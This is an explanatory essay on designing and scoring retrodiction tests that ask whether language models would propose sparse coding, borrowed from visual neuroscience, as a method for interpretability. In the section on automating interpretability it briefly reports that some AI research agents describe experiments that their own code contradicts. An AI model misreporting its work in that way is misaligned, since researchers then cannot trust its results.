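# Retrodiction tests of whether language models propose apt cross-field methods for interpretability

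## What the test asks and the terms it needs

In a retrodiction test, a language model tries to make a discovery that people have already made, using only what they knew beforehand. The discoveries here come from interpretability research, the branch of machine learning that studies what happens inside neural networks. Interpretability researchers have taken several methods from other fields. The best known is sparse coding, a technique from visual neuroscience that describes each signal as a sum of a few elements from a large learned dictionary. In this example, visual neuroscience is the source field, meaning the field the method comes from.

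For example, an experimenter might set the cutoff, the date after which no literature may reach the model, at about 2021. The experimenter then tells the model that researchers who study single neurons in a network keep finding ones that respond to several unrelated things, which blocks their analysis, and asks it to suggest a method. If the model suggests sparse coding, it may do so because the problem has the structure that sparse coding needs, or because a paper in its training data had already used sparse coding on this very problem, which would be recall. The two are hard to tell apart because the answer may be word for word the same.

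### Neurons, features and superposition

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights that were fixed during training, adds up the results and usually passes the sums through a simple function. The numbers a layer produces for a particular input are its activations, and each position in the list is a neuron. People design the training procedure, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) stresses that nobody specifies what the model learns from it. Interpretability researchers try to find out what a model has learned by studying its internal computations.

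Early results were encouraging. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) drew on thousands of hours of work on individual neurons, with examples from an image classifier called InceptionV1. Many of its neurons have a meaning that a person can name. Some respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each neuron at its own orientation. Deeper in the network, features for eyes, snout and fur combine to represent a dog head. If every neuron had such a clear meaning, one could read the network more or less as a wiring diagram.

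Other neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One in the same classifier responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. Olah and colleagues looked at the images that excite it most and found whiskers and cat eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, with no common element. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can examine separately. In March 2020 Olah and colleagues hoped either to "unfold" the network, so that each polysemantic neuron became several pure ones, or to train networks that never developed such neurons. The most similar existing work they could cite, on disentangling representations, mostly dealt with features that researchers already knew about. In the test, a model would receive a problem statement close to this one.

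A network can represent a feature (a property of the input) as a direction, meaning a particular mixture of neurons, rather than as a single neuron. In a layer with only two neurons, whose activations can be negative or positive, any state is a point on a plane. One neuron's activation gives the point's horizontal position and the other's gives its vertical position. Each feature is an arrow from the origin. When a feature is present, the point moves along its arrow, and when two are present, the movements add. Two features can lie along the two axes, so that each neuron has a single meaning. But if the layer stores five features, with arrows evenly spaced like the spokes of a wheel, nearly all of the arrows point at least partly left or right, and the neuron that gives the horizontal position responds to all of those features. Storing more features than neurons in this way, as overlapping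 directions, is called superposition.

The overlap causes false readings. Neighbouring spokes are 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is fully on, a reading along the next spoke shows about 0.3 of full strength for a feature that is absent. Later arithmetic in the network can discard small false readings if few features are on together. But if all five are on at equal strength, the arrows cancel and the point sits at the centre, as it would with none of them on. The arrangement therefore works only for sparse features, which are absent most of the time.

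In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on this case, with five features and two dimensions. The network kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three when the features were dense, but it stored additional features when they were sparse, even though they interfered with each other. This shows that superposition can happen. It is less certain how much superposition explains polysemantic neurons in large language models, and Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis there.

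*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives two rival explanations. There may be no more features than neurons, but the features are not aligned with individual neurons, or noise during training may spread one feature redundantly over several neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* adds the possibilities that representations are not linear, or that they are compositional without containing features.

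These alternatives affect what counts as proposing sparse coding for the right reason. If the features only sit at an angle to the neurons, rotating the axes is enough, and a large dictionary adds nothing. Sparse coding is useful when the features add together, only a few are present at a time, and they outnumber the neurons. Superposition meets all three conditions, which is why Elhage and colleagues say that finding the directions in an already trained network looks like "a relatively standard sparse coding (or dictionary learning) problem". Structural fit is a match between the conditions a method needs and the conditions the new problem meets, whatever words the two fields use. A model that reasons "polysemantic neurons, therefore sparse coding" has not checked whether those conditions hold.

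A model with a 2021 cutoff would not have to invent that step from nothing, though, because the diagnosis was already in the literature. In 2020, *Zoom In* used the word "superposition" and suggested that networks spread features over many neurons to fit more of them in.

### Novel, feasible, apt, adopted

Discussions of machine-generated research ideas tend to conflate four kinds of merit, though a proposal can have any one of them without the others. A proposal is *novel* if nobody had applied the method to the problem before the cutoff. It is *feasible* if researchers could have carried it out with the data, computers and mathematics they had at the time. It is *apt* if the method has structural fit with the problem. It was *later adopted* if researchers went on to use it.

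Principal component analysis is a standard statistical method that finds the directions along which data vary most. It is easy to run on a network's activations, and Jeffrey Elman did so for a small recurrent network in 1991. By 2021 it was therefore feasible and already in use, but not novel. It is not apt for a layer in superposition, because it returns directions at right angles to one another, and there can never be more of these than there are neurons. For the wheel with five spokes, it can return only two directions. It may still be useful for other questions.

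It is even easier to propose a method that is novel but doesn't fit the problem. For example, fitting epidemic curves to a layer's activations would probably score well on novelty, and a student could try it in an afternoon, but nothing in the layer corresponds to contagion. There is some evidence that novelty involves a trade-off in machine-generated ideas. *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale* (2026) checked the predictions of theories written by language models against recent papers and found that the theories generated to be novel were riskier.

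A method can also become more widely used than its fit to the problem justifies. Saliency maps, which score each part of an input by how much it is meant to have affected the output, are widely used. Yet different ways of computing them can give quite different explanations of the same prediction. Barez and colleagues also note that some are insensitive to the model's own parameters, which is a problem for a method meant to explain the model.

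Sparse coding itself is the reverse case, an apt and feasible proposal that was slow to gain a following. In March 2021, Yun, Chen and colleagues applied it to BERT, a language model with 12 layers, in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*. They saw no recognizable meaning in BERT's individual dimensions, so they learned a single dictionary for the activations of all the layers. One of its elements responded to the word "left" in the sense of departing. A simple classifier given only this element's strength at the fourth layer could separate the verb "left" from the word's other uses with an F1 score (which penalizes both misses and false detections) of 96.5%, compared with 96.3% for a copy of BERT that had extra training for labelling parts of speech. One well-chosen word is weak evidence for the method as a whole, but it does show that the method could work with the tools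 available at the time. Wide use took longer. Barez and colleagues give mid-2024 as the date when sparse autoencoders (small networks that learn such a dictionary) were used to extract features from models with billions of parameters.

This paper makes "about 2021" too imprecise a cutoff. The training data of a model with a December 2021 cutoff could include the application of sparse coding to BERT's activations, while a model with a January cutoff would have to propose it without that example. Even the January model's data could include the earlier work that Yun and colleagues built on, which had split up fixed word vectors in the same way. In that work, "apple" came out as a weighted sum with 0.22 of mobile phones and IT, 0.16 of fruit, 0.11 of organism and some other parts. Because the idea developed in stages, whoever runs the test has to decide which stage counts as the discovery.

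A retrodiction test also uses adoption as a proxy for aptness, because adoption is what the historical record shows, but the proxy is imperfect. Besides finding the feature directions after training, Elhage and colleagues considered training a network without superposition, or combining the two approaches. In their toy networks, a penalty on the activations was enough to remove superposition but increased the error, and they expected the increase to be large in a serious network. A model that suggested such a penalty in 2021 would have made an apt proposal of doubtful feasibility, but it would not have named the method that most people went on to use. The scoring rules need to specify how much credit such a proposal gets.

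### Wide reading and recognizing a fit

Bruno Olshausen, one of the four people behind the BERT paper, had published founding work on sparse coding 25 years earlier. His involvement is a natural way for the method to have been borrowed, but it doesn't show what other researchers had been missing. Borrowing a method requires someone to have read about it and someone to notice that the new problem meets its conditions. In people, it is hard to tell which of these was missing. An interpretability researcher who did not think of sparse coding in 2020 may never have come across it, or may have heard a lecture on it and not seen the connection.

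When a human researcher fails to propose a method from another field, it is seldom clear whether they hadn't read about it or didn't recognize that it fit the problem. With a language model, an experimenter can separate these explanations, at least in one direction. The model's training text covers nearly every field, including ones that few machine-learning researchers read. The experimenter can also check its knowledge directly by asking it, in a separate conversation, to explain sparse coding and say what the method requires. If the model explains sparse coding well but doesn't bring it up when told about polysemantic neurons, it knew the method and failed to recognize the fit.

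Success is harder to interpret, because training data broad enough to cover sparse coding will also include the later papers that apply it to networks, unless the training cutoff really excludes them. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues test whether models rediscover ideas or recite them by restating landmark discoveries as puzzles without the field's own terms. A model that solves such a puzzle has at least not matched one phrase to another, but it might still recognize the old problem. A further check is to alter the problem itself. If the description says that most features are present most of the time, a model that proposed sparse coding because it fit the problem should withdraw it, while one that relied on memory may well propose it again.

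### Why the answer matters

Some researchers expect AI to do much of the interpretability work that remains. Goodfire, an interpretability company, writes in *You and your research agent* that AI agents will likely play a major role in the field's progress. *Prospects for alignment automation* estimates with 66% confidence that open-ended interpretability research, meaning the development of new paradigms, will be automated between 2027 and 2030. The estimate assumes that such research consists of tasks that take 40 to 1,000 hours, and that the length of task AI can handle doubles every 100 to 250 days.

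The expectation is weaker if progress depends on borrowings that models cannot find. Length may be the wrong measure of such a step. Once somebody has thought of sparse coding, trying it on a network is not an especially long job; the difficulty lies in thinking of it. The mechanism that *Prospects for alignment automation* has in mind is to train research agents on an automatic reward, which goes up when a new interpretability method helps a second agent to solve unseen tasks better or with less computation. A reward like this can tell a good method from a bad one after an agent has proposed both, but something still has to propose the good one. (Trial and error on a large enough scale might do it, and an agent could then arrive at sparse coding without ever noticing that neuroscientists already had it. Whether that would be affordable is another question.)

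Agents have so far mostly shown a different ability. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, describes models such as Claude and Gemini as already carrying out interpretability research when instructed. It identifies the bottleneck as reviewing and trusting their results, because some agents report experiments that their own code contradicts. But an agent that runs a sparse autoencoder on request has not shown whether it would have thought of the idea itself.

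How much this ability matters also depends on what interpretability researchers still want to achieve. Anthropic's interpretability team worked for years towards a full account of how networks compute. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team now gives more weight to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. Much of that work may need only existing methods, applied quickly and at scale, and a model that cannot borrow methods from other fields could do a good deal of it. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the older goal of understanding networks completely and argues that its core problem is still open. Solving that problem with an idea from another discipline would require a person or a model to recognize that the idea applies.

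## How such a test is built and scored

To run a retrodiction test, the experimenter chooses a past breakthrough, sets a cutoff date, assembles the literature from before that date, writes a problem statement, samples proposals from the model, and judges them against the answer key (the historical method and its acceptable equivalents). The experimenter already knows the answer, and that knowledge can inadvertently influence almost any of these steps.

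### The Einstein Test

The Einstein Test is the fullest general protocol so far. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld, 2025) proposed a first version, and in May 2026 a larger group, including the computer scientists David Harel and Peter Stone, set out the procedure in detail. In their running example, special relativity, the system receives what physicists knew before 1905 and has to solve the problems that led Einstein to the theory.

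The developers first give a testing team the system's architecture, specification and training procedure. An expert committee then picks a breakthrough that the system has not seen and compiles all the knowledge available up to that point and nothing later. The system may train on this collection and consult it during the test. Next, the testing team describes the unsolved problems that scientists of the time faced. While the system works, another group of experts acts as its research assistant. If it requests an experiment's result, they supply the data, provided that scientists of the period had done the experiment or could have. The run ends when the system announces a solution, insists on a wrong one, or gives up. It passes if its solution is formally equivalent to the historical one or supersedes it.

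The group warns that the problem description may contain a "guiding hand", because testers who know the answer may highlight facts whose relevance nobody could see at the time. This is hard to avoid, and their own example arguably has the same problem. They suggest challenging the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks, which no physicist had measured by 1905. Time dilation is a consequence of the theory the system is supposed to find, so mentioning it already reveals that time is not absolute.

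Parts of this protocol suit interpretability better than physics. The research assistants would have an easy job, because the networks that people studied in 2020 still exist and most experiments on them take hours. But formal equivalence, which works for a theory made of equations, is a poor criterion for a method, because two methods can do the same job on a network without being formally equivalent. The answer key therefore needs more thought. The protocol also doesn't specify how many breakthroughs a system must reproduce to pass.

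They present the test partly as a step towards a prospective one, in which a system receives everything now known and tries to find something new. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) similarly ranks success on a problem that is still open above rediscovery with a held-out date, and both above rediscovery alone. It argues that the last does not establish creativity, because the target may have been in the training data or have shaped the benchmark. The drawback of a prospective test is that scoring may have to wait years. Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, froze 200 machine-generated astronomy questions in August 2026, and the scoring cannot begin before 2031.

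### Choosing the case and the reading

A borrowing makes a good test case if the written record shows the problem before the solution, and if the source field already had the method by the cutoff. Sparse coding meets both conditions. Researchers also need enough time after the cutoff to adopt the method, and Mao recommends at least four years. With a cutoff in January 2021, for example, a two-year window would have closed before sparse autoencoders came into wide use, and the scorer would have recorded sparse coding, the right answer, as a method that few researchers adopted.

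Choosing only famous successes also biases the test, because the right answer is then always to borrow a method. A model that recommends a neuroscience technique for every problem would seem insightful. A negative control, meaning a case where borrowing is the wrong answer, guards against this, and saliency maps can serve as one.

The reading list can reveal as much of the answer as the problem statement. In *Reconstruction*, Chen, Fei and colleagues (2026) ran the closest thing to a large retrodiction test. They took 643 recent papers from six fields, gave models only the earlier works each paper cites, with neutral codes replacing the references' identities, and asked for five hypotheses about what the paper proposed. But whoever compiled each bibliography already had the paper's idea. A paper that applies sparse coding to a neural network will normally cite the neuroscientists who developed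 it, so its reference list would reveal the source field to the model.

*GIANTS* (He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives models even less to read. They see summaries of just two "parent" papers and have to predict the insight of a later paper that combined them. The paper divides discovery into selecting the parents and generating the insight, and tests only the second part. That is a sensible way to study synthesis, but when one field borrows a method from another, selecting the parents is most of the difficulty. For example, a model that is given a paper on polysemantic neurons and another on sparse coding has little left to discover.

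A broader collection avoids this. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) froze the literature of four research areas at the end of 2025 and let models search it before writing proposals. It then compared the proposals with papers published in 2026. For each area, it started from 20 to 22 landmark papers, collected the papers that cite them, and added every work that at least two of those papers cite. The resulting collections range from about 30,000 to about 95,000 papers. A collection built this way for interpretability would include neuroscience only where interpretability researchers were already citing it. A fairer collection for testing whether models can borrow a method from another field would add samples of similar size from many unrelated fields, including the one the method came from.

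### Two wordings of the same problem

Suppose the cutoff is January 2021 and the answer is sparse coding. The problem statement might read:

> Many neurons in a trained image classifier respond to several unrelated kinds of input, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore cannot explain the network by describing its neurons one at a time. Suggest a method that would help.

Or it might read:

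> A layer represents features as overlapping directions. It has many more features than neurons, and only a few features are present in any one input. Suggest a way to learn all the directions from the layer's activations, without labels.

The second wording gives the answer away because it lists the conditions that sparse coding needs and describes what it produces. A model that answers correctly has matched a technique to its definition, which a student of signal processing could do without having seen a neural network. The hard part is inferring from cat faces and car fronts that the features might be sparse and outnumber the neurons, and the prompt already states that conclusion.

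Checking dates would not catch this, because everything in the second wording could predate the cutoff, including the idea of superposition, which was already in print. The prompt hints at the answer by selecting the few facts that point to it from everything people had written about networks by then.

The first wording has the opposite weakness. It omits how many features there are and how often they occur, so it gives no reason to prefer sparse coding over a simple rotation of the axes. A model that names sparse coding at once may only be naming a popular technique. The test can address this by using research assistants, as the Einstein Test does. The missing facts can then stay in the literature and the network, and the model has to ask for them. If it asks how many inputs activate a typical direction, and proposes sparse coding after learning that few do, that is some evidence that it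 checked whether the method fits the problem.

Another precaution, though an imperfect one, is to take the wording from a text of the period. Olah and colleagues were writing without hindsight when they hoped to "unfold" the network, but the word already suggests a larger set of units.

Mao's astronomy test shows that a small change of wording can affect the result. A system generated ten questions about the atmospheres of distant planets from papers published up to 2020, and Mao compared them with the findings of later papers. In the most striking case, the system's original question assumed that one planet's low water content was real. Before the test, people who knew the later literature reworded the question to ask whether the low water content was real or an artefact of the analysis. Three of the later papers found that it was an artefact. Mao acknowledges that only the new wording allowed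 this result to count as a refutation. Mao published a log of such edits and maintains that this one did not introduce the answer into the question. A stricter design would have given the rewording to someone who did not know the answer.

### Lucky hits

A model gives different answers on different runs, so experimenters usually sample several proposals, and each one is another chance to hit by luck. Let *p* be the chance that a single proposal matches the answer key for reasons that have nothing to do with fit. All *k* independent proposals miss with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the probability of at least one hit is

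$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

A model that picked at random from a list of fifty methods would have *p* = 2% for each proposal. It would name the right method at least once 18% of the time with ten proposals and 64% of the time with fifty. A claim that a model "rediscovered sparse coding" therefore means little unless the experimenter also reports the number of attempts.

The formula assumes that the proposals are independent, but those in Chen and colleagues' test were not. For the best single model in each field, 14.6% of hypotheses matched the real paper. With five hypotheses per paper, the formula predicts at least one match for 54.6% of papers, and the actual figure was 55.1%. The close agreement is probably partly a coincidence. Some papers are easier than others, which concentrates the matches in fewer papers and lowers the figure, while the instruction to make the five hypotheses distinct spreads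 the matches across more papers and raises it.

In a second set-up, four models reviewed one another's hypotheses and a tournament selected five winners. The share of matching hypotheses rose to 35.6%. Each model also served as a judge but skipped its own hypotheses, so it judged slightly under four of the five on average. For that number, the formula predicts at least one match on roughly 80% of papers, but the actual figure was 57.1%. Most of the extra matches fell on papers that already had one. When five proposals restate one idea, they are only slightly more likely to produce a match than a single proposal.

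An experimenter can limit these problems by fixing *k* in advance, starting each proposal in a fresh conversation, and reporting both the hit rate per proposal and the chance of at least one hit. Mao also requires that the proposals be saved in a permanent file before anyone looks at the later literature, and that nobody edit them afterwards. Otherwise the text drifts towards what the evaluators have since learned.

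### Hits and false alarms

Even a high hit rate per proposal may not mean much. A model that suggests sparse coding for every problem will also suggest it for polysemantic neurons. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a similar failure in automated physics. Researchers often accept a simplified description of a physical system if the current values of its variables predict their later values. A description that sets every variable to zero predicts perfectly, since zero stays zero, but contains no information about the system. It passed the test on 124 of 129 chaotic systems. The paper therefore separately measures how often a test accepts genuine candidates and how often it accepts empty ones.

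Proposals can be scored with the same two measurements, a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. The hit rate is how often the model proposes the method when given a problem the method fits, and the false-alarm rate is how often it proposes the method when given a problem the method doesn't fit. The hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate shows how many times as likely the model is to propose the method for a problem it fits as for one it doesn't.

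In an invented example, one model proposes sparse coding in 60% of attempts where it fits and 50% where it does not, a ratio of 1.2. A second model proposes it in 40% of attempts where it fits and 4% where it does not, a ratio of 10. Counting only hits would favor the first model, even though its proposals are less reliable. If half of the problems suit sparse coding, about 55% of the first model's proposals are right, hardly better than chance, compared with about 91% of the second's.

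Repeated sampling reduces this advantage. If the second model makes ten independent attempts at each problem and one mention counts as a success, it succeeds on 99% of the suitable problems and 34% of the unsuitable ones, so the ratio falls from 10 to about 3. With a hundred attempts, it succeeds on nearly all problems of both kinds. Allowing many attempts can therefore hide a model's ability to tell suitable problems from unsuitable ones, which is another reason to report results per proposal.

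The choice of unsuitable problems matters just as much. If they come from distant subjects, such as crop yields, a model can earn a high ratio by associating the word "polysemantic" with sparse coding, as it would if it were relying on recall. The unsuitable problems should therefore be worded much like the real one but lack conditions the method needs. The simplest way to write them is to alter the real problem until the method no longer fits. Saliency maps provide a different kind of check. A model that endorses them uncritically has raised a false alarm about saliency, but this does not measure its false-alarm rate for sparse coding, because its training data may cover one method more than the other.

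### Who decides what matches

Chen and colleagues use language models to decide whether a proposal counts as, for example, sparse coding. The judging model is given the title and abstract of the real paper and a single hypothesis, and answers yes or no. It should answer yes if both describe the same problem and essentially the same mechanism, whatever the wording, and no if the hypothesis takes a related but different approach to the same question. For example, one of the papers measured how much text a language model can memorize. A hypothesis that proposed training models on random sequences, so that they could not generalize, and then counting the stored bits was a match.

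Such judges can be too generous. Mao tested one by having it assess each question against papers retrieved for a different question. The judge reported that later research had engaged with the question in 74% of the genuine pairings and 20% of the mismatched ones. It made fewer false matches when the questions were specific. For one group of sharply worded questions, the count fell from 12 out of 16 with the genuine papers to 1 with the mismatched ones, but for a group of vaguer questions it fell only from 11 to 5. The same check would work here by scoring proposals for an unrelated problem against the sparse-coding answer key and counting any match as the judge's error.

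Using human judges does not guarantee reliable scores. Two people independently labelled 90 of Mao's items, and their agreement beyond chance was 0.17, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two recent language models agreed with each other at 0.60, but neither agreed with the professional annotators at more than 0.21. Checking the judge only against another model would therefore have made it look far more reliable than it was. He-Yueya and colleagues report a better result, a rank correlation of 0.76 between their judge's scores and the average of two human raters' scores on 60 items. Their raters had the easier task of comparing two short texts for similarity, while Mao's annotators had to decide whether a body of research had "substantially" answered a question.

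Mao concludes that the labels were at fault and recommends fewer of them, with conditions that a judge can check. *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale* takes a similar precaution. Each prediction comes with a "strong test requirement", written in advance, which states the exact comparison that a later paper must report before it counts as evidence. An answer key for sparse coding could follow the same principle. The proposal would have to learn directions from the network's activations without labels, and in addition

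- allow several directions to add up in one activation,
- allow more directions than there are neurons,
- require that only a few directions are in use at a time.

A proposal that meets all of these conditions is a full match even if it never mentions sparse coding. Dictionary learning and sparse autoencoders are acceptable equivalents. Principal component analysis meets only the first condition. Ordinary clustering meets the second and third but not the first, because it assigns each activation to a single group and so cannot describe an input that contains two features.

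Partial credit can follow the same list. Zhong and colleagues split each research idea into five parts, including the problem, the motivation and the proposed approach, and weight each part by its rarity. If a share *q* of human papers have a match for a part among similar human papers, that part has weight $-\log_2 q$. A part that half of them match has a weight of 1, and a part that an eighth match has a weight of 3. This keeps a model from earning points for obvious parts. In a retrodiction test, it would also make sense to give no credit for the problem, since the model is given it.

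Weighting by rarity can give an essential requirement too little weight. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all proposals let directions add up, a quarter require that only a few are in use, and an eighth allow more directions than neurons. The weights are then 1, 2 and 3. Clustering would receive five points out of six, even though it doesn't let directions add up, which is essential. The headline figure should therefore count only full matches, with partial credit in a separate column. Averaging a single similarity score can also hide how many proposals are good. On the ten-point scale that He-Yueya and colleagues use, one small model averaged 4.75, which by their rubric means the right topic without the core contribution. But an average in that range could also come from a mixture of excellent and useless proposals.

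A judge should also distinguish correct answers from leaked ones. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) counts a response as leakage only if it contains, word for word, a name that first appeared after the cutoff and that the model could not have invented by itself. A response that describes the right method in general terms passes. This rule avoids penalizing proposals the model worked out itself, but it misses leaks in which the model remembers a paper and paraphrases it.

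### Apt methods that nobody adopted

An answer key taken from history gives no credit for good ideas that researchers passed over. Ideas can be passed over for reasons unrelated to their quality, and Mao gives an example. One of the ten questions was about carbon dioxide on the planets of the star TRAPPIST-1, and nobody could begin to answer it until the James Webb Space Telescope was operating. If the telescope had been five years late, the question would have been scored as ignored.

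Most unmatched proposals are probably not good ideas that researchers overlooked, though. Zhong and colleagues had experts review proposals without knowing which came from models, and the experts gave the worst ratings to model proposals whose ideas no human paper shared. These ratings are averages for proposals in four broad research areas, so some unmatched proposals may still be good, but the result suggests that an experimenter should not assume they are.

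Evaluators should score aptness separately from matches to the historical answer. Reviewers who do not know which method researchers adopted could check each unmatched proposal against the conditions of the problem. Researchers can also test an interpretability proposal more directly by trying it. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues store a known set of features in superposition, so researchers can check whether a method recovers them. A proposal that does is apt for that network, even if nobody has ever used it. It should not count as a hit, because it doesn't match the historical answer, but leaving it out of the report would understate what the model can do.

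A model's score should be compared with what human researchers achieve. When Zhong and colleagues scored the 2026 papers against one another, the idea-matching score was only between 10.5% and 13.9%, depending on the area, so a perfect score was not a realistic target for the models. Likewise, very few of the people working on polysemantic neurons in 2020 proposed sparse coding, so a model that fails to propose it has done no worse than most of the field.

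### Why two cases are not enough

The experimenter needs more than one target and one negative control. If sparse coding is the only target and saliency maps are the only control, a model that answered by tossing a coin would get both right one time in four. Sampling a thousand proposals would measure precisely how often the model suggests sparse coding for this one problem, but not how well it would do on another cross-field borrowing.

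The number of problems needed depends on how large a difference the test should detect. For the two invented models above, a standard calculation (5% significance, 80% power) gives about 20 suitable and 20 unsuitable problems to distinguish rates of 40% and 4%, and nearly 390 of each to distinguish 60% from 50%. Zero false alarms on a small set is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate. If a model has none on ten unsuitable problems, its true rate could still be as high as 26%, and a hit rate of 40% would be only about 1.5 times that.

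Small samples can make these comparisons unreliable. Mao's pilot, with ten questions per system, supported three conclusions about how question generators compare. Two of them needed revision after Mao reran the baseline generators with up to 125 questions each. One of those two was that almost every method does equally well at asking questions that later research takes up. In the larger sample, later research took up 96% of a language model's questions and 73% of those from random templates.

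More cases would have to come from other borrowings, and four candidates have a clear source field. Causal mediation analysis measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step, which in a network might be a single neuron. Influence functions estimate how a prediction would change if a particular training example were removed. Representational similarity analysis compares two systems by which inputs, from the same set, each represents as similar. Shapley values divide a joint result among its contributors according to each one's average contribution, and here the contributors are the parts of an input.

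| Method | Source field | Date of import | How well it has held up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal mediation analysis | Statistics and the social sciences | 2020, for language models | Well; researchers still use its central step of changing an internal activation and watching the output, though results depend on how they make the change |
| Influence functions | Robust statistics | 2017 | Fairly well; still in use, but only in approximate form for large networks |
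| Representational similarity | Neuroscience | 2017 to 2019 | Partly; useful for comparing whole layers, unreliable for showing which parts correspond |
| Shapley values | Cooperative game theory | 2010, widespread from 2017 | Partly; very popular, but costly to compute exactly and open to theoretical objections |

The evidence behind the verdicts varies in strength. *Test of Time* (2025) credits Koh and Liang with importing influence functions in 2017 and uses the method to trace a language model's answers back to the documents behind them. This shows that influence functions are still used, but not that they are reliable. The objection to Shapley values comes from Bereska and Gavves, who mention that attribution methods in general have fundamental limitations.

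The evidence on representational similarity is more direct. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* examined linear CKA, a common similarity score that compares two networks' activations as a whole. Randomly rotating the proposed mapping between the networks destroys the correspondence but does not change the score. In four comparisons of language models, a test that relied on this score or on reconstruction accuracy accepted 12 of 20 deliberately meaningless mappings. A test that disturbed one network and checked whether the mapping carried the effect over to the other rejected all 20. Representational similarity could therefore serve as a target when the problem statement is about how alike two layers are, or as a negative control when it is about which parts of them correspond.

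These four bring the total to six, still far short of 20 of each kind. Altered versions of the same problem can add trials, but they are not independent cases, since a model that has learned one borrowing well will tend to do well on all its variants. A test with enough independent cases would probably have to draw on borrowings from all of machine learning, or from other sciences too, with interpretability as a small part of the sample.

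As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published this exact test on methods that interpretability borrowed from other fields, although searches may have missed one. Chen and colleagues used the closest method, and 120 of their papers are from machine learning, but they report one result for that whole field and do not separate out ideas taken from other disciplines. The later sections therefore report the nearest evidence: tests in other subjects that hide later papers, experiments on borrowing between distant fields, and problems altered to show whether a model is recalling the answer.

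## Sparse coding, the method a model should recover

Sparse coding began as an explanation of how simple cells in the visual cortex respond to images. Each simple cell responds to an edge or bar at one angle and scale in one small part of the visual field. By the mid-1990s, several researchers had tried to make a learning algorithm develop similar detectors from natural images alone, but none had obtained a complete set. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, obtained one by making the algorithm represent each image with only a few active elements.

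### The original method

They treated a patch of an image as a weighted sum of basis functions, which are small images that serve as building blocks:

$$I(x,y)=\sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y).$$

Here $I(x,y)$ is the brightness at one point of the patch, $\phi_i$ is a basis function, and the coefficient $a_i$ is the amount of it in this patch. All patches share the same basis functions, but each has its own coefficients. The algorithm looks for the basis functions and coefficients that minimize

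$$E=\sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y)-\sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)\Big]^2+\lambda\sum_i S\!\left(\frac{a_i}{\sigma}\right).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the patch and its description. The second is a sparsity penalty, in which $\sigma$ is a scaling constant and $S$ is a function such as $|x|$ or $\log(1+x^2)$. The constant $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. With $|x|$ and $\sigma=1$, one coefficient of 1.41 gives a penalty of 1.41, while two coefficients of 1, which have the same sum of squares, give a penalty of 2. The penalty therefore favours descriptions that put most of the activity into a few coefficients.

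For each patch, the algorithm finds the best coefficients while holding the basis functions fixed. It then adjusts the basis functions slightly to lower the average cost over many patches. Olshausen and Field ran it with 192 basis functions on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of the American northwest. After about 400,000 presentations, most of the basis functions had become small oriented edges at various scales. They resembled simple cells reasonably well, though they were less elongated (1.3 times as long as wide, compared with about 2 for the cells).

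Another of their experiments matters more for interpretability. They built artificial images from known components, with only a few active in each image, and the algorithm recovered those components even when they overlapped. So the method can find the components that generated the data, at least when the data are sparse.

The same paper explains why principal component analysis, a more obvious method, fails. The patterns it produced spread over the whole patch, unlike the small edges the cells respond to. They also looked the same for scrambled images that had as much coarse and fine detail as natural ones but no real edges. This is because the method uses only correlations between pairs of pixels, which the scrambling preserves.

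A patch of 16 by 16 has 256 pixels, so a dictionary of 192 elements had fewer elements than the patch had pixels. The follow-up paper, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), concentrated on overcomplete dictionaries, which have more elements than the input has effective dimensions. Such a dictionary can describe the same patch exactly in many ways, and the penalty selects a description that uses few elements. Decomposing a layer in superposition requires this overcomplete version of the method.

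### From image patches to activations

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied the idea to a layer's activations. Their sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ and computes

$$\mathbf{c}=\mathrm{ReLU}(M\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b}),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}=M^{T}\mathbf{c}=\sum_i c_i\,\mathbf{f}_i .$$

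ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of the matrix $M$ is a feature direction $\mathbf{f}_i$, and the numbers $c_i$ are the latent activations, which give the amount of each feature. The vector $\mathbf{b}$ shifts the threshold at which each latent switches on. Training adjusts $M$ and $\mathbf{b}$ to minimize

$$\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2+\alpha\|\mathbf{c}\|_1 ,$$

where $\|\mathbf{c}\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the latents. With $S(x)=|x|$, Olshausen and Field's cost has exactly this form. Cunningham and colleagues also fixed the length of each $\mathbf{f}_i$ at 1. Otherwise the SAE could make the directions longer and the latents smaller, which would lower the penalty without making anything sparser.

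| | Visual cortex | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Image patch | Activation vector |
| Dictionary element | Basis function $\phi_i$ | Feature direction $\mathbf{f}_i$ |
| Amount of each element | Cell response $a_i$ | Latent activation $c_i$ |
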